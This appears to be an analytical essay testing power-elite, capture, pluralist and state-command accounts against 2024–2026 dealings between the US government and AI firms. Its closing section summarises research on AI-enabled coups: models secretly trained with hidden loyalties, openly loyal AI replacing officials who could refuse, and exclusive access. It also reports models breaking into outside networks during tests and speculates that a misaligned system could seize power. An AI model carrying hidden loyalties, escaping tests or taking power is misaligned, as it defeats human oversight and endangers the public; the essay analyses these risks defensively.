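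The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is now voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is close to the Democrats, but the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on June 26. "Licensing" seems to describe June accurately, when two companies could not offer their models widely until officials agreed. It is less certain that the government has a lasting system, because it has intervened only twice. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

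By Dahl's test, the government temporarily prevailed over both companies. It delayed OpenAI's broad launch by twelve days and kept Anthropic's models restricted for eighteen days. Sacks had warned Trump that a later president might make voluntary review compulsory. Trump's administration came close to doing so within the month, using an export power that the order does not mention.

### The lunch at Évian

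On June 17, while Fable 5 was still offline, the heads of American AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch that was part of the official programme of their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. The executives included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They reportedly proposed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models, provide impartial analysis of their abilities and risks, and help governments cooperate. They also proposed that a US-led coalition establish global rules for AI.

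Austin Sarat, a professor of jurisprudence and political science at Amherst College, saw this as Mills's theory in practice. In The Fulcrum's *At G7 Meeting, AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World's New "Power Elite"* (2026), he argues that Mills would not have been surprised to see technology leaders trying to make public decisions, but would not have imagined that they would do it so openly, or that presidents would let themselves be photographed treating executives as equals. Sarat thinks the fear of losing a race with China drives governments into this partnership, much as the Soviet Sputnik satellite led Washington to spend more on space and weapons. He hopes that writers and organisers will build an opposition to it, as Mills did in his time.

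The executives' proposals support Sarat's argument better than the seating does. An executive who tells governments what kind of body should set standards for his products, and which country should lead it, is trying to shape the agenda before any vote. The comparison with Sputnik also fits Mills's view that a sense of permanent emergency strengthens an elite.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He treats the White House's phrase "coordinated action" as a sign that government and industry are coordinating, but in the order it refers to coordination among government departments. He also cites the absence of military leaders from the lunch to show how far AI companies have risen, but this is awkward for an argument about Mills, whose elite included the military. Sarat does not identify any decision that the executives won at the lunch over someone else's opposition.

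An invitation to such a meeting shows that governments want to hear from these companies and don't mind being seen with them, but the events of that summer suggest it shows little more. Altman sat with heads of government on June 17, and nine days later he had to limit his company's most important launch because one of those governments asked him to. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic had been invited to the signing of an order they supported, but Sacks, who was no longer an official adviser to the president, helped stop the signing with a phone call.

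### A framework only its participants can read

The June order gave agencies sixty days to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). White House staff went over it with companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Three people familiar with the talks told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

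A few details leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review will not cover cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes the White House and the companies working on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the leaked parts don't seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

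Corporate lobbying may explain the exemption for open models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is a prominent advocate of such models. He met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the talks, and Nvidia's staff took part in them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they had a commercial reason to want cheaper open models covered as well. But nobody has published what any of these companies asked for. Officials may instead have exempted open models because the government can't arrange a limited release for a model that anybody can copy.

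Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large developers have read the review rules while most open-source developers have not, and reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish them. An exemption helps a small developer only if it can be sure its next model qualifies, which it can't check without seeing the rules.

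The government has a good reason to keep the test itself secret, because foreign hackers could learn from a published test which abilities worry the NSA most. That doesn't explain why it must also hide the procedure, such as who selects the trusted partners. A Semafor columnist offers the less sinister explanation that the government has little to hide because it has not yet worked out how to evaluate the models companies are submitting.

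In a letter of August 3, five senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and gave six senior officials 30 days to explain it. The senators did not object to restricting dangerous models, but they asked what the standards and legal authority were, which officials decide, and how a company can appeal. They also asked about any changes to models that officials had demanded from developers, formally or informally.

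The senators' main argument was that customers who can't rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones. Their evidence is uneven. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, but share prices rise for many reasons. They also described a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during an internal evaluation, and the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because an American one kept refusing to help. The incident shows that refusals can drive customers away, but not that Washington's unpredictability caused the refusals.

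The signatories' complaint about process is much stronger. Mark Warner, one of the signatories, is vice chairman of the Senate committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, yet he had to ask in a public letter who makes these decisions. Mills placed Congress at the middle levels of power, and on this question it was not even getting the information it needed to act. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can share them with foreign governments.

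Dahl's test can't be applied to the August framework because it requires knowing what each side wanted, and the public knows neither the companies' requests nor most of the result. It can't be applied to the talks that got Anthropic's models back online either, because nobody outside knows what the company gave up, if anything. The choice of trusted partners is hidden too, so the Center for American Progress can imagine a president secretly giving early access to only one political party. The public facts fit a framework that companies wrote for themselves about as well as one that officials imposed on them, so it would be a mistake to assume, as Mills suspected, that secrecy conceals an elite.

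### Decisions made elsewhere

The White House and the companies it invites do not settle every case. The following five went through a company's own management, state governments, Congress or the courts.

| Decision | Who wanted what | Who had prevailed by early December 2026 | Who was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training, September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI wanted to secure its systems after a research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI, with no known opponent | Any outside body with a public role in the decision |
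| Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | The states wanted published safety plans and incident reports; the White House wanted federal rules to override state laws that burden AI companies | The states | Voters in the other 47 states |
| California's suit over OpenAI's July break-in | California wants to hold OpenAI responsible | Nobody yet | The company that was attacked, which did not bring this case |
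| Bills in Congress on frontier AI | Sponsors want a regulator that can block dangerous models | Opponents of such a regulator, since none of the bills is law | Most Republicans |
| Antitrust suit over a slowdown | Chatbot subscribers object to AI leaders' support for slowing development | Nobody yet | The federal government, which Anthropic had asked for an antitrust waiver |

OpenAI's pause concerned training and evaluation, which come before release and may matter more. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, so a review timed to a model's release might have come too late to prevent it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires an internal review before a model moves from research to use by staff,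 and again before release. These are serious measures, but OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume. Nobody is known to have resisted, so the pause is not a contest in Dahl's sense, but it does show how much of the decision still belongs to the company.

The state laws are a better example of an outside check because Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge such laws. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the news site The Paypers, California's law has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order. The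 law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

None of these three laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. They are not a simple defeat for the industry or the White House either, since Semafor reported in May that OpenAI was itself seeking state regulation and that the White House had told the company it could go ahead. The administration threatens states over AI laws, so in letting a leading company pursue them it may have been making an exception for a favoured firm, or it may just have been inconsistent. The states still forced the disclosure of some information, which is more than the senators had achieved with their letter.

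California's lawsuit goes further, because a court could make OpenAI pay for harm that has already happened. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state calls the July attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit is only weeks old, but if California wins, every developer will have a reason to test its models more carefully, regardless of who has been talking to the president.

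Congress could settle the question of release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, roughly as Hassett suggested in May. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although doing so is a central aim of the White House.

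The White House's moves may have made such a law slightly more likely. In May, an industry source told The Daily Signal that Democrats had become more willing to negotiate over a national framework after hearing that the administration was considering a review of new models (*Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). For now, though, the president can tighten or relax the process without asking Congress, and the June order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

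The antitrust suit bears most directly on whether AI executives can act as a group. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that subscribers argue the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing down. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public statements in favour of the same policy are weak evidence of a secret agreement, and Amodei and Altman disagreed about whether they needed permission to talk. But the risk of such suits gives the heads of rival AI companies a reason not to decide together how fast to go without the government's permission.

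## What the cases share, where they differ and which account of power fits

The table applies the four tests to the six cases. "Partly met" means some of the evidence fits the test and some does not. "Unknown" means the facts are secret or nobody has traced a result to the tie.

| Case | Shared or exchanged posts | Converging interests | Common outlook | Joint decisions with little outside check |
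|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | Not met: buyer and seller keep separate staff | Partly met: both want looser buying rules, at little cost to either | Unknown: sellers have reason to echo a customer | Unknown: most terms are secret |
| Executives in the Army Reserve | Partly met: senior in business, junior in the Army | Partly met: both want more commercial technology | Partly met: the Army chose people who already agreed with it | Not met: they only advise |
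| Officials who joined AI firms | Partly met: only Nakasone clearly moved between command posts | Unknown: the firms' reasons for hiring are mixed | Partly met: Chhabra and Anthropic already agreed on chips | Unknown: nobody has traced a decision to one of them |
| Investors and executives in government | Met: Feinberg and Musk held powerful posts | Partly met: investors gain from larger, faster purchases | Partly met: a small circle, but Sacks wanted out of the Iran war | Partly met: they shaped policy, but Congress and the states resisted |
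| Break with Anthropic | Partly met: Anthropic employed former White House staff | Partly met: both wanted Claude in use until the terms divided them | Not met: they split over surveillance and weapons | Not met: the government decided alone |
| Release of powerful models | Partly met: Sacks had only an advisory seat | Partly met: wide but incomplete support for a voluntary review | Not met: firms and officials were both divided | Unknown: the August framework is secret |

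Only one of the 24 results is "met", and thirteen are "partly met". The evidence for ties between people is much better than the evidence for joint decisions, partly because appointments are public, while most contract terms and the framework for reviewing models are not. Three of the five unknowns are in the last column. Joint decisions may therefore be more common than they look, but at present the argument for an AI power elite depends mostly on the kind of evidence Dahl thought insufficient.

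The same people also keep appearing across the six cases, so the cases are not independent pieces of evidence. Driscoll swore in Reserve officers and later joined OpenAI. Sacks drafted AI policy in office and helped stop an order after he had left. OpenAI is involved in every case except the appointments to government. One would expect this overlap from a small elite, but it would look much the same if reporters were following a few famous people from one story to the next.

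The firms and the government agreed most easily when neither had to give up much. Both wanted faster purchases, more commercial technology and few binding rules. But in the break with Anthropic and the restrictions on new models in June 2026, somebody had to give something up, and both times the government got most of what it wanted. These conflicts deserve more weight than the other cases because they show what happened when the two sides wanted different things.

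Apart from Musk's, the strongest personal ties are to investors and to firms such as Palantir and Anduril, rather than to the companies that train the models. The open conflicts with the government involved two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How far big business still holds together

Mills's theory depends on corporate leaders being able to act as a group, and some of the sociologists who have studied them most closely think they no longer can. Mark Mizruchi, in *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), argues that the heads of the largest companies were fairly united and moderate after the Second World War. He explains why in a Niskanen Center interview, *The Role of the Corporate Elite in Politics, with Mark Mizruchi* (2021). Though not liberals, these executives accepted some regulation, taxes and unions because they thought their companies needed a stable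 country. Most Americans trusted the federal government, unions were too strong to ignore, and the executives knew one another from the same clubs. In 1942 some of them founded the Committee for Economic Development to plan how to avoid another depression after the war.

*Elite fragmentation and the decline of the United States* (Mizruchi and Hyman, 2014) describes how this unity ended. Once business had won its fights with government and the unions, it had less reason to stay organised. The large commercial banks lost their central position, and a wave of takeovers in the 1980s divided business leaders further. By the 1990s they could no longer act together, although they were getting better at winning individual favours from the state.

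Mizruchi started this research in the 1970s under Mills's influence and then regarded big business as the villain. He now thinks that the old elite did a lot of good, at least compared with its successors. Mills's admirers may find this awkward, because Mills feared that same elite.

In *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, Chu and Davis (2016) measured the decline on company boards. In 1974 more than 90 people each sat on the boards of five or more major American companies, and in 1994 at least 75 still did. By 2012 only one person, the university president Shirley Ann Jackson, sat on five boards in the S&P 500, an index of large listed companies. The counts may not cover exactly the same companies, but the fall is far too large for that to matter.

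These directors created a disproportionate share of the links between companies. A director on *n* boards links *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of companies, so one person on five boards creates ten links, while five people who each sit on two boards create only five in total. Vernon Jordan, who sat on nine boards for much of the 1980s and 1990s, linked 36 pairs. In 1997, directors with four or more seats connected 258 of the S&P 500 companies in a single group. By 2010, the largest such group had 17 companies.

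The main cause of the decline was a change in whom companies wanted as directors. A director with many seats had once brought prestige and useful news from other boards. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, such a director looked too busy to pay attention. From 2004 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from anyone on more than six boards. That rule applied to fewer than ten people, so it reflected the new attitude more than it caused the decline. When Chu and Davis simulated companies keeping their old preferences, the average distance between companies in the network hardly changed.

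The loss of links may also have weakened political agreement. In a simulation using the 1997 network, two executives on the same board differed by an average of 24 percentage points in the share of their donations that went to Republicans. With the 2010 network, the difference was 30 points. Because these donations were simulated, the results are better evidence that losing links could weaken agreement than that it actually did.

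Domhoff disagrees with Mizruchi about how business leaders reach agreement. He doubts that bank boards ever produced it, and gives more weight to policy groups and think tanks, such as the Business Roundtable and the Council on Foreign Relations, where executives discuss national questions directly. Shared directors also still connected 220 of the 250 largest companies in 2010–2011, about as many as in 1935–1936, though the average company had only half as many links. In *Fractured?*, a reply to another critic (Andrew Collins), Mizruchi allows that business leaders may have reorganised themselves but thinks it unlikely that they are united.

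A divided elite can still prosper. Mizruchi and Chu (2025), in *The power of fragmented elites*, point out that the elite's relative economic gains were at historic lows in the middle of the twentieth century, when large corporations were fairly united, and have reached historic highs as business leaders have become more divided. So Mizruchi's thesis does not imply that business has lost power to the public. The AI executives are a small example. They took opposite sides on the order for reviewing new models, yet the order Trump signed did not require any of them to take part.

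### Ties that a count of directors misses

Research on company boards covers frontier AI firms poorly. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not exist in 2012, and an index of listed companies leaves out private start-ups and venture funds. Singh (2023) extended Chu and Davis's work past 2010 in a thesis and found that women and non-American directors had become better connected, but she too studied the boards of large corporations. American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors, so rival AI labs would share few directors even if they cooperated closely.

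Investment ties AI companies to each other and to officials in ways that a list of directors would not show. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) notes that Microsoft backs OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Google therefore owns part of a company whose models compete with its own. Accountable.US's *Vice President Vance Retained Stake In A Venture Capital Fund* (2025) reports that J. D. Vance kept up to $1.265 million in venture funds he had helped to manage, at least until the end of 2024. One of the funds had invested in at least four companies that won contracts from the Trump administration. The amount is modest, and there is no public evidence that Vance had any part in the contracts.

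AI labs also depend on cloud companies, which are often their investors too, for the computers that train and run their models. The government can put pressure on a lab through these companies. Amazon and Google, for example, are both military contractors and Anthropic investors. Hegseth's order to contractors, if taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing power and two of its main investors. The order failed in court, but it was a much larger threat than the loss of a Pentagon contract. That threat depended on supply and investment ties between companies rather than on shared directors.

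Government posts are the other large gap. Chu and Davis looked only at boards, but the sociologist Michael Useem, whose work on the "inner circle" they were testing, also identified its members by high government positions and service in policy organisations. Feinberg, Kratsios and Sacks would be easy to find by Useem's method, but a count of directors might miss all three.

Counting investments, suppliers and government posts will produce many more ties than Chu and Davis found, because training AI models takes so much money and computing power that nearly every important company has some connection with every other. If any investment counts as evidence of an elite, no finding could show that the elite was divided. Dahl made the same complaint about theories of hidden rulers. A tie should count for more if someone has used it to change what another organisation did, or at least tried to,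 as Hegseth did with Anthropic's suppliers.

### A "great fusing" or a broken trio

In May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* claimed that the American government and the technology giants were "fusing into a codependent superstructure", in which the government needed the companies' expertise to stay ahead of China and the companies needed its help to get energy, data, chips and minerals. It pointed to White House support for Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, and to the AI executives who joined Trump on a tour of the Middle East. It also described a new class of middlemen, including Musk, Sacks and Andreessen, who moved between Silicon Valley and Washington and shaped policy while still profiting from technology. These middlemen closely resemble Mills's go-betweens.

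Axios was right about the shared interests, which go well beyond any single sale. Later events weakened its evidence of a lasting union. Musk and Trump were quarrelling in public within weeks, and Sacks left his White House post the following March. Axios had also cited a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a bill that the House had just passed, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Axios reported that established leaders such as Zuckerberg had "rushed to align" with the movement. If so, some of these companies were adapting to a new administration and could do so again after the next election.

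The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?*, also from 2025, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the leaders of business, the military and government no longer set the national agenda together. It relies partly on Chu and Davis's figures. It adds that the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which loosened limits on political spending, let right-wing billionaires drown out more moderate executives. Many business leaders think Trump's tariffs are bad for the country and even for their own companies, but the article argues that most have either joined him or given in to intimidation.

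The article contains little about AI. It also overstates how united Mills thought the elite was, so a quarrel between a president and some executives is weaker evidence against him than the article suggests.

Both articles can be largely right because Axios described one industry's dealings with the White House and The New Republic described American business as a whole. Under Mizruchi and Hyman's distinction, companies that can't act together may still get favours one at a time, and the leading AI and chip companies have each bargained with the administration for themselves. When Hegseth turned on Anthropic, its rivals took the work. A more united business elite might have protected Anthropic, if only because any other member could be next.

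### Whether the generals are partners

Mills thought the military had gained more than anyone from the arrangement he described. But in the AI cases, uniformed officers rarely seem to decide anything. Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael, who set the Pentagon's buying policy and handled the dispute with Anthropic, are all civilians. The main exception is the director of the National Security Agency, usually a serving general or admiral, who determines which models qualify for the government's voluntary review.

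Senior officers have also had little job security. Trump fired General CQ Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, in February 2025. ABC News' *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Hegseth had fired or sidelined at least a dozen generals and admirals.

The Army lost several of its leaders in 2026:

- General Randy George, the chief of staff, left in April at Hegseth's demand, a few weeks after the Iran war began and more than a year before his term was due to end. Less than ten months earlier he had sworn in the first technology executives in the Army Reserve.
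- General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the Army in Europe and Africa, announced his departure in the summer. Scribner (2026), in *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*, cites a report that Hegseth had resisted efforts to extend his career.
- Driscoll, the Army's civilian head, resigned at the end of August.
- Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia lost his job as the Joint Chiefs' head of strategy and planning in October. Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, notes that his predecessor had left a little more than a year before, reportedly after months of clashes with Hegseth.

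On November 17 Trump nominated General Christopher LaNeve to succeed George (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve formally nominated for Army chief of staff role*). LaNeve had been Hegseth's senior military assistant. The Senate usually confirms such nominees easily, but Inquisitr's *Trump nominates Gen. Christopher LaNeve as Army chief of staff* (2026) relays a New York Times report that he may not have enough votes. It also relays a Guardian report that George had pressed for an inquiry into an unauthorised Army helicopter flight near the home of the musician Kid Rock, and that Hegseth blocked it. Hegseth did not explain why he fired George, so outsiders cannot be sure that this dispute was the reason.

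CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026) reports Hegseth's statement that the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals across the military. That figure includes abolished posts as well as firings. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* (2026) counts at least 20 senior people, some of them civilians, who lost or left their jobs.

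Dismissals alone don't refute Mills. President Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, and five years later Mills still described generals as members of the elite. It matters more whether the generals can win an argument with the civilians above them. There is no public example of them doing so against Hegseth, and in 2026 they could not protect their own colleagues. The reports do not connect any of these departures with AI, so the departures are evidence of the generals' overall standing, not of who controls military AI.

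The military as an institution has done much better than its generals, both in money and in its new role in judging commercial AI models. Mills was writing about professional officers whose careers and judgement civilians had come to respect, perhaps too much. His account does not easily extend to Hegseth and Feinberg, though a defender could say that they hold the military's command posts today. A defence secretary who replaces professional officers with his own former aide does not seem to give them the respect Mills described.

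Some generals do have the business ties that Mills would have expected. Before General Dan Caine succeeded Brown as chairman, he had retired from the Air Force and gone into investing. DefenseScoop reports that he became a venture partner at Shield Capital and Ribbit Capital and an adviser to Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI. *Joint Chiefs Nominee's Ties to Trump Family Raise Concern About Ethics, Influence* (2025) adds that his military experience did not meet the legal criteria for the post. In February 2026, after Brown had lost the chairmanship, Shield Capital (2026) announced that he had joined its national security advisory board, so the firm has recruited two successive chairmen.

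These moves are good evidence that generals and investors belong to a connected circle, but they do little to show that the military holds power. Caine has his position because the president brought him out of retirement, and Brown joined Shield only after the same president had fired him. Generals seem to be subordinate to the president's civilian appointees while they serve and to act as partners of business when they are out of uniform.

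### Which account fits

The sociologist Heather Gautney has updated Mills's theory in *The New Power Elite*. Current Affairs' *Who Are the “Power Elite”?* (2023), an interview with her, presents the theory as a way to explain, without a conspiracy theory, how high-level decision-makers shut out ordinary people. Applied to AI, the explanation would be that executives, investors and officials don't need to plot because they already think the rapid growth of American AI is in the national interest. The appointments of investors and executives to government fit this account best, because they pass one of the four tests and partly pass the others. The break with Anthropic fits it worst, since the government made a major decision about military AI over a leading firm's objections. The weakness of the generals is also a problem for the account, because it leaves Mills's elite with two strong partners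 instead of three.

The AI Now Institute's account is closer to capture. It argues that large technology companies use the race with China to win subsidies and avoid regulation, and that they seek steady public contracts, often military ones, because their business is unprofitable. The claim that they need government money was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, when OpenAI and Anthropic have large sales elsewhere. The institute's wider point, that officials have come to treat the companies' growth as a public goal, is stronger.

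The capture and power elite accounts fit the same case best and the same case worst, which may be why people often confuse them. Telling them apart would take an example of an appointee from business who put the industry's interests ahead of what the president or the armed forces wanted, and no public example exists. Sacks came closest when he pressed for federal rules to override state AI laws, but Trump wanted that too.

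People who think the state is in command mostly mean the president. *Trumpism*, an essay in the openly partisan socialist journal Links, borrows the sociologist Max Weber's term "patrimonialism" for a government in which the ruler treats public power as his own property, chooses staff for their loyalty and gives favours to friends. That description is too simple for an administration whose members argued for weeks over reviewing AI models, but it explains why Trump's allies can be powerful one month and out of favour the next. The break with Anthropic fits state command best, while the moves of officials to AI firms fit it worst, because a government in full command of an industry would not lose its experts to that industry so readily.

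Pluralists can reply that theories of oligarchy tend to ignore the fights that rich people lose. Of the cases, the release of powerful models fits pluralism best, because companies, officials and states wanted different things and none got everything. The Pentagon's contracts fit it worst. The firms competed hard over who would supply the Pentagon, but not over whether it should use AI in this way. Objections from Congress and the companies' own employees changed little.

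The state command account best fits the two open conflicts, where the four accounts differ most, but with two large qualifications. Hegseth and the Commerce Department acted against particular companies over particular products, and neither took charge of the industry's plans. On most AI questions, the White House also wanted much the same as the industry, so it did not need to command anyone. Pluralism is right about the limits on federal power, since a court blocked most of the measures against Anthropic and the states went ahead with their own laws. Mills's account is better at explaining appointments than the outcomes of conflicts.

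The most reasonable reading of 2024 to 2026 is that the president and his appointees favoured the AI industry as a whole but could punish any one company in it. That is more of a hierarchy than the partnership Mills described. The unpublished framework for reviewing models could change this judgement. The capture and power elite accounts would both look considerably stronger if the framework's text and the records of the talks showed that the companies wrote the rules and officials adopted them over outside objections.

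## What advanced AI could let a small ruling group do without

In 2026 the president and his appointees could punish an AI company, but like the elite that Mills described, they still needed many people to carry out their decisions. Officers, clerks, engineers and soldiers could refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a newspaper about it.

The elite of Mills's day was checked by its need for people to carry out orders, and arms makers could not remove that check because a tank still needed a crew. An AI company may be selling systems that do the crew's work. If its models can replace the people who used to carry out orders, those at the top could act with far less help, so a close tie between the company and the government would matter more than the older ties with arms makers did.

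The law professor Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that practical limits have constrained American presidents more than constitutional ones. One person can't supervise nearly three million federal employees, who may delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. President Truman joked that Eisenhower, used to the Army, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein expects AI to change this, because a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every government memo against what the president would probably want.

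*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes the checks that would be lost if AI systems replaced civil servants. A civil servant who receives an unlawful order may refuse because they fear prosecution under the next president or find the order repugnant. An AI system has neither reason to refuse unless someone builds one in. A system designed to keep government secrets would not go to the press, as people did over the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. It could also carry out an order before a court had time to intervene.

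The best real measure of how many people AI could replace comes from military targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American history. The corps did this in exercises, with at least 21 companies working on the software, so a long war might take more people. Civilian agencies are also adopting AI quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a government inventory that listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch in April 2026, about half of them in operation or on trial. The total doesn't show how many of these uses replaced anyone.

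### The Forethought report's argument

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, apply this reasoning to illegal seizures of power. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power, or keeps it illegally, has needed many people's help, above all from soldiers and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, so a plot without wide support usually fails.
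3. AI that does their work as well as they do makes their help unnecessary.
4. A very small group in control of such AI could therefore seize power, even in an established democracy.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which concerns AI that outperforms people at nearly all of this work. Today's models can do much more of a clerk's job than of a soldier's. The report describes three ways a small group might come to control the more capable systems.

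A small ruling group could replace staff with AI that openly obeys particular leaders. Each replacement can look sensible by itself, so nobody has to announce a plot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper systems should replace human operators, and that refusing these systems would be irresponsible.

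An AI model could also have a hidden loyalty. Someone at a developer could secretly train it to serve him, and the government could install it after it behaves normally in tests. If AI systems help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people use AI far stronger than anyone else's for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and build up their advantage until nobody can stop them.

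| Route | Who has to take part | Whether a firm and officials must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | Leaders who can replace staff, and whoever supplies the model | Usually, unless the government trains its own model or uses an open one |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone who can alter a model's training | No; officials only have to install it without finding out |
| Exclusive access | Whoever controls the strongest models | Only if officials need the company to give them access |

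So only openly loyal AI normally requires the kind of partnership Mills described, and even then the company may have no say. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download Llama and run it. A hidden loyalty works best when officials and company executives are not close enough to share what they know. Cutting ties between AI firms and the government would therefore protect against some of these dangers but do little about others.

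### An order to cancel 50,000 passports

Suppose a president orders officials to cancel the passports of 50,000 people who attended protests against him. The order is plainly illegal. At first, the government has photographs of the crowds but no AI. An analyst can identify ten people a day, and a clerk can cancel twenty passports a day. The president wants the work done in fifty working days. Later, a model does both jobs.

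| Work | People who could refuse before | Who could refuse after |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the order | 5 officials and lawyers | 2 officials |
| Identifying the protesters | 100 analysts | Nobody |
| Cancelling the passports | 50 clerks | Nobody |
| Supervising the staff or running the system | 15 supervisors | 1 administrator |
| Supplying the model | Nobody | 1 company |
| **Total** | **170** | **4** |

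One clerk among the 170 people can't stop the work by refusing, because another can take over her files. But if half the analysts refuse, identifying the protesters takes another ten weeks, which gives courts and Congress more time to act.

Needing fewer people has an even larger effect on secrecy. If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling a judge or a journalist, the chance that at least one of *n* people talks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 97 per cent for 170 people and 8 per cent for four. These figures are only illustrative, because in reality people embolden or frighten one another. The president can also choose four loyal people much more easily than 170.

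The company may not be able to refuse either, which would leave three people who could. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. If the government runs the model on its own computers under a contract that allows "all lawful uses", and its lawyers call the order lawful, the supplier might learn of the cancellations from the news.

The example also assumes that the 170 would have been a good safeguard. Human staff can refuse terrible orders, but that doesn't make refusal likely. People have carried out such orders in large numbers. At My Lai, soldiers committed a massacre, although others later exposed it.

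### What could still stop a small group

Competition among AI companies is a good protection against hidden loyalties, because if one company's model turns out to secretly serve somebody else, the government can still use the others. It does much less to help a company that wants to refuse an order, as Anthropic found when its rivals took over its classified work.

Several suppliers may also depend on the same company. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering it. The paper treats this as a hitting-set problem, which involves listing the parties that each way of recovering control depends on, then finding the smallest group with at least one member on every list. If three labs supply models to the armed forces, but all three models reach the troops through one company's platform, each list contains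 a different lab and the platform company. That company could block every recovery by itself, however many labs use its platform.

The Maven Smart System makes the US military somewhat dependent on one company, Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir is the system's main software integrator, and the Joint Staff and the combatant commands all use it. Palantir could not disable everything, because the military has other systems, but adding a fourth or fifth lab to Maven would not reduce the dependence on Palantir.

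Unreliable models are a problem for plotters too. In 2026 models from several labs broke into outside companies' systems during tests, and a plotter's life would depend on something like them. A commenter on an online summary of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a small group can't easily use people to check its AI, since the aim was to do without people. This should deter a careful plotter, but leaders fairly often overestimate their weapons. The same commenter suggests that such an attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims its users did not intend, to take power for itself.

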